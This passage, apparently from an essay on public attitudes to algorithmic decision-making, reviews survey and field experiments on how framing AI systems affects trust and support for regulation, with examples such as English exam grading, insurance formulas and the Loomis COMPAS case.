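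Other messages do affect support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation among a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Those messages described AI's benefits and did not claim that it was neutral. In a survey reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who saw more risk in AI and trusted it less were more likely to support slowing or banning it. Reassuring people that a system is only mathematics might therefore weaken support for rules if it makes the system seem safer, but a correlation cannot establish this.

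Telling people about a system's weaknesses can reduce trust in the government that uses it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment on tax administration with 1,198 participants. Average trust in government was 3.31 in the comparison group. A positive account of AI raised it by 0.41 points, while accounts that stressed dependence on the system, or difficulty in contesting or assessing it, lowered it by 0.55 to 0.65. An agency that wants to be trusted may be tempted to say little about whether anyone can check its system.

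### Volunteers, students and judges

Chris is imaginary, and the people who judged his treatment earned 67 pence for about four minutes' work. They had nothing to lose if the system was wrong, and nobody measured whether their opinions lasted. Students in England could compare the model's grade with their teacher's and lose a university place over the difference. Their protests fit Dietvorst's findings better than they fit the labelling results, because many of them believed they could see the error. A driver who gets an insurance quote usually can't tell whether the estimate used to set it is wrong, which may help explain why insurance formulas rarely provoke protests.

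Experiments probably disagree in large part because they test different tasks and differ in whether people see the system make mistakes. People readily let a system assign maintenance work, whatever the system is called, but resist letting it judge a person's tone of voice. A reassuring label can make the most difference for tasks like judging tone, before anyone has seen the system make a mistake.

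One field experiment used real decisions instead of imaginary ones. Researchers recruited more than 1,500 American workers for paid online tasks and randomly gave them an algorithm or a human as the boss who hired them and assigned the work. Over three waves of surveys, they found no evidence that having an algorithmic boss changed support for AI in public policy. This is better evidence about the effects of experience than a vignette, but a short online job is very different from a parole hearing.

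Legislators and judges also differ from volunteers in that they usually hear from both sides. A bank's lobbyist may tell the European Commission that logistic regression is ordinary statistics, but a civil rights group can reply that it is being used to decide who gets welfare. The Wisconsin justices in *Loomis* were closer to someone reading a vignette, because they got few answers about how COMPAS worked. Pennsylvania's judges ignored their risk tool for practical reasons that a survey about its name would have missed. To test whether wording sways officials, researchers would have to vary the description in officials' real briefings and compare their decisions.
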